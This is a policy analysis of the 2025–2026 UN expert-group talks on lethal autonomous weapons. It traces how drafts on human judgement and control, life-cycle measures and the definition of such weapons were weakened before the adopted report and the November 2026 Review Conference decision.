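Britain's 2022 policy on military artificial intelligence opposes weapons that would operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement throughout their lifecycle". But it allows that involvement to consist of setting a system's limits in advance instead of supervising it live. In Geneva, Britain's delegate warned that focusing only on one point in the life cycle could miss other forms of governance that help keep hostilities lawful.

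The Netherlands, where two advisory bodies popularised the "wider loop", proposed a two-part approach with six other European states in 2022. States would outlaw lethal weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulate the rest. The first part excludes almost nothing a regular army would want, since a weapon launched under orders is already within a chain of command. Any real restriction has to come from the second part, and the Geneva group spent three years trying to write such a restriction.

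### What the drafts required before September

The GGE on LAWS draft of 18 December 2025 was more specific than any of these policies. It treated "context-appropriate human judgement and control" as necessary for the use and effects of the weapons to comply with international law. When using the weapons, states should maintain a responsible chain of command, keep each weapon within a defined perimeter, and limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements it could undertake by itself.

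A separate part covered the time before deployment and the rest of the life cycle. States should review the legality of new weapons, and do so again after changes that significantly affect how the weapons find and engage targets. They should test weapons in realistic simulations, train the people who would use them, and reduce bias in the data and automation bias in the users. They should also ensure human judgement and control throughout the life cycle.

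The draft introduced these earlier steps as something states should do "in addition to their legal obligations". The phrase was not meant to let good testing excuse a careless attack, but "should" made the steps recommendations. In March, *Box IV* (2026), a statement by the international campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, urged negotiators to delete the phrase because the coalition wanted the life-cycle steps to become legal requirements themselves.

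The draft's section on accountability used stronger language, under which states "must" ensure individual accountability, including by operating the weapons within "a responsible chain of human command and control". Stop Killer Robots (2026) replied that chains of command must always be human, and that nobody can be meaningfully responsible without meaningful control over the weapon. The second point is more important, because the week-long hunt for rocket launchers would have a human chain of command from the minister to the launch crew, and still nobody would see any of the 60 vehicles.

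At the March session, over 70 states supported a binding standard of human control, according to the Lieber Institute. The United States rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. A Pakistani delegate later explained that this would replace a required ability to act with a standard of conduct. A commander who thinks hard and launches in good faith, but then cannot affect the weapon, has shown care but may have had very little control.

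The chair, the Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch, circulated a draft final report on 7 July. It kept "human judgement and control" and made clear that this did not have to mean constant, direct control. It was stronger on the life cycle than the December text. The ICRC welcomed its requirements that weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, and that they be tested in variable as well as realistic conditions.

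Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement to the final session, singled out four measures in the July draft's paragraph on the human role:

- a responsible chain of command in which a person can assess legal and ethical questions;
- limits on scale, target type, time, space and number of engagements;
- an assurance that only a human can change the target or the mission parameters;
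- the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon.

The first of these can be met largely through organisation. The other three would constrain what happens after launch, even if designers and planners have to prepare for them much earlier.

### The September argument over indirect control

When the experts began their last week of meetings on 31 August, the chair proposed new wording to win over the sceptics. "Human judgement and control" became "control and human judgement". People could exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they determined from the attack's anticipated effects that the use would comply with the law. The list of measures no longer included a limit on the number of engagements.

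Delegates spent hours on the change in word order, which left "human" describing only the judgement. Pakistan objected that this encouraged people to think a machine could control itself. The worry had some basis, since Britain's delegate explained that human mechanisms were only one facet of the controls a force may need. Finland pointed out that a weapon's own software might abort an attack when its users no longer could. This could save lives, and a force would be wise to build it in, but it is a safety feature. Calling it control makes it harder to say what people themselves still have to do.

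The clause about determining compliance mattered more. Israel wanted to remove it because some might read it as requiring a human determination for each specific use. Israel argued that people may exercise judgement through system design, operational limits, mission planning and the decision to activate, so the text should require only that the use be lawful. Norway and Pakistan thought the clause too weak. Norway feared it would suggest that a determination before activation was enough even if circumstances changed. Pakistan argued that the determination could replace control, regardless of how far people could still restrain the weapon afterwards.

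Norway, building on an Irish proposal, suggested wording that allowed indirect control at different stages of the weapon's life cycle. People would still have to judge whether the use was lawful in its actual circumstances and remain able to act on that judgement, including when changing circumstances required a reassessment. Singapore had already objected to the Irish version, under which people would keep that ability throughout the weapon's operation. It thought this implied constant control, which would contradict the idea of autonomy, and pointed out that an air defence system may have only seconds to respond. Norway answered that the phrase did not mean constant supervision, but that people must be able to apply a judgement to the weapon at the moment the law requires one.

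The ICRC's position was close to Norway's. It accepted that the law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon, but held that the law does require people to control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. It considered the listed measures a minimum that states could not treat as optional. Because the measures set no maximum area or duration, states could adapt them to the weapon.

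Although the United States rejected "human control", its delegate named three measures that the rules on attacks always require: a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the expected effects, and steps to limit harm to civilians. In response to concern about long gaps between launch and effect, the United States also proposed measures to redirect, suspend or cancel an engagement, or otherwise monitor and intervene, "to the extent feasible".

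That proposal is close to Norway's, but the word "feasible" leaves a gap. If designers leave out a data link, the crew cannot feasibly intervene after launch, so a duty limited to what is feasible requires little of them. A procurement office could therefore decide years before an attack how much control anyone will have during it. Norway's wording would make the missing link a problem for the designers, at least where the law was likely to require a second look.

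Belgium noticed that the clause on mission parameters let "a human" authorise a substantial change without specifying who, so an employee of the manufacturer could approve it. Belgium wanted the approval to come from someone operating the system. Distributed control is open to this kind of evasion because it includes decisions by many people without always specifying who is entitled to make them.

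### What the group adopted

On 3 September the chair circulated a revised draft. He had deleted the paragraph against states manufacturing or acquiring weapons that nobody could use lawfully. According to a United Nations transcript, he explained that some delegations found "shall" too much like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. Switzerland called the remaining text the minimum needed to move forward and warned against further cuts.

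On the evening of 4 September, the chair suspended the meeting and stopped the clock, a diplomatic device for finishing after a deadline. The group adopted its report by consensus early the next morning, though the official date is 4 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) calls the result "significantly watered down" and says that Russia and the United States, among others, insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean magazine Hankyoreh 21, compares the final report with the June draft and finds further deletions.

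Paragraph numbers shifted several times during the week, so the table follows the subjects instead.

| Subject | Stage | June and July drafts | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human role | Each use, though people may act earlier | "Human judgement and control" needed | "Control and human judgement" needed |
| Effects that users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires | Each use | Use prohibited | No separate prohibition |
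| Number of engagements | Each use | Among the limits listed | Not listed |
| Changes to targets or mission parameters | Each use | Only if a human makes or authorises them | Accounts conflict |
| Ethical considerations | Each use | Part of the assessment in the chain of command | No mention |
| Making or acquiring weapons that nobody could use lawfully | Earlier | States to refrain | No such clause |
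| Predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability | Earlier | Required | No mention of these terms |
| Changes to existing weapons | Earlier | Review of changes that affect targeting functions | No such clause |
| Legal review of weapons | Earlier | Included | Still in the text hours before adoption |

The sources conflict over what happened to the clause on mission parameters on the last evening. Hankyoreh 21 lists it among the clauses missing from the final report, but hours before adoption Türkiye was still recording its understanding of a paragraph 36(d) on that subject. Delegates may have removed the clause in the final hours or replaced it with something weaker. Israel and the United States had both objected to it.

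The scope of the applicable law is also disputed. Human Rights Watch reports that the text now covers only the law of armed conflict. Presenting the report a week later, the chair spoke of "international law applicable in armed conflict", which could include arms control treaties and perhaps human rights law. When the United States proposed a similar phrase during the session, Norway thought it meant much the same as the wording it replaced.

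The deleted prohibition on weapons with unforeseeable effects is the most serious loss for anyone who wants a limit on single attacks. According to Hankyoreh 21, the United States objected that it duplicated another clause, under which states may use the weapons only in accordance with international law. Israel argued that the law requires a reasonable effort to assess expected harm from the information available, but does not require users to foresee the weapon's own effects. These objections conflict. Deleting the clause changed little if it only repeated the law, but if it went beyond the law, then states disagree about whether a commander may launch a weapon without knowing what it will do, and the report no longer settles the question. Austria said the clause fully reflected existing obligations and that no delegation had questioned it before.

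Deletions at the earlier stages also matter. A delegate from the University of Nottingham had defined traceability as recording, preserving and reconstructing a system's inputs, outputs and behaviour. Someone investigating the hypothetical network strike would need such records. Russia, India and Israel said the meaning of terms such as traceability and explainability was unclear. The chair's summary of the report mentions a requirement that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances, but meeting that requirement would not provide a record of what a weapon did.

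### A definition that reaches across networks

The report is stronger on what counts as an autonomous weapon. Paragraph 25 describes "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair stated for the record before adoption that an attack in which people select a specific group of targets themselves, such as a particular formation, is different from one in which they give the system a class of targets and let it choose among them. A weapon that chooses within a class is still autonomous.

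Under that reading, the definition might not cover missiles that divide up among themselves a line of tanks chosen by their crew, but it would cover the week-long hunt for launchers. A state could not avoid the definition by arguing that the minister had already selected the targets by approving launchers as a target set. This conflicts with Roorda's claim that the weapon in such a case selects nothing, but it determines only what the definition covers, not what is lawful.

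The phrase "operating together" replaced the earlier requirement of functional integration, and the chair said that it conveyed the same meaning. Sari doubts this on EJIL: Talk!. He contrasts components designed to make a weapon work, such as a missile's launcher, with looser networks in which different sensors and programs may contribute to each strike. Which combination counts as the weapon may then change from one strike to the next and may be impossible to determine in advance. A sensor that might feed information to an autonomous weapon could need a legal review under Additional Protocol I, even if it is neither a weapon nor a means of warfare.

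For networked autonomy, this wide definition could do more than the weakened clauses on testing, because it gives lawyers a reason to examine the drone, the server and the munition together. But they can't review every combination that might arise, so an armed force would have to either limit which components may work together or accept that some combinations will be used without review.

### One text, several readings

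No party blocked the consensus text, but the parties and campaigners disagreed about what they had accepted. Türkiye's statement that evening is the clearest example. Türkiye said it would join the consensus on the understanding that the text creates no new legal obligations and that "must" refers only to duties each state already has. Because it is not a party to Additional Protocol I, it would conduct legal reviews only in accordance with its own obligations. It did not accept that references to control and human judgement set a new standard or require constant direct control at every phase of use. It also did not want the group's work to be a step towards a binding instrument.

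Human Rights Watch criticised the cuts but considered the final text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. It valued the definition, the affirmation that compliance requires human control and judgement, and the restrictions on systems that cannot comply with the law. It still wanted meaningful human control. It had also asked for a ban on weapons that target people, but was willing to leave that to the negotiations.

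The ICRC had taken a similar position on the July draft, which it called a "strong and sufficient basis" for negotiations. It repeated its call for a ban on weapons that target people, partly because a machine might attack soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. It also feared that police forces or armed groups would acquire such weapons. Distributed control would not fully answer those objections, because better planning by a careful army would not stop others from misusing the weapon later.

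Stop Killer Robots (2026) had also urged states in August to start negotiations from the draft, and counted more than 70 states ready to do so. By the end of the session, Human Rights Watch put the number at 76, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties.

### Whether life-cycle wording adds duties

Life-cycle wording adds a duty when it requires a state to do something it could otherwise skip, such as reviewing a weapon again after a software update. The December and July drafts contained several such steps, although many were only recommendations. The adopted report contains fewer, and if Türkiye's reading is right, even its "must" clauses create no new obligations.

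The report is not a treaty and does not formally replace any duty, so the precautions in Article 57 still apply to the states bound by them. The danger is that states could use the text to argue as if it did replace those duties. A government could point to its legal review, its tests and the limits it programmed, call these indirect control, and treat the question of control over a particular attack as answered. The wording that Norway and Pakistan opposed would have made this easier, because a good-faith determination on the first morning of the launcher hunt might have covered the whole week.

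Their alternative shows that life-cycle wording doesn't have to work this way. It accepts control at earlier stages but requires people to judge the actual circumstances and be able to act on their conclusions. A commander who launched enough weapons for 60 strikes over a week, with no way to learn that farm traffic had moved into the area, would probably fail that requirement even if the weapons had been tested very well.

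States that defend control through earlier stages should want firm rules for those stages, but several did not. Israel listed system design among the ways to exercise judgement but questioned the terms for explaining and tracing what a system does. The United States relies on testing and review in its own directive, but Human Rights Watch names it among the states whose objections weakened a text that lost its references to design and development. Governments may have good reasons to keep such rules national, including secrecy and the variety of weapons. But outsiders must then largely trust that states exercise the earlier control, and they have fewer limits on the later attack to rely on.

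### The November decision

The report, sent to the convention's Seventh Review Conference, recommended that the parties endorse its elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. At the preparatory meeting in September, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. It argued that only a mandate to negotiate would resolve the remaining issues. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own forms and methods of human control.

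The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, which the United States, Russia and other major military powers had opposed. Jurist reports that the parties instead gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draw up an international instrument. They will decide whether it will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework after the drafting is finished. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate negotiating mandate, and Stop Killer Robots criticised the delay to prohibitions on autonomous weapons that target people.

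By then the coalition counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Under the convention's consensus rule, that majority cannot adopt an instrument if any other state objects. In 2027 the drafters can try to restore the limit on engagements or the prohibition on unforeseeable effects, but the states that opposed those clauses in September can block them again.
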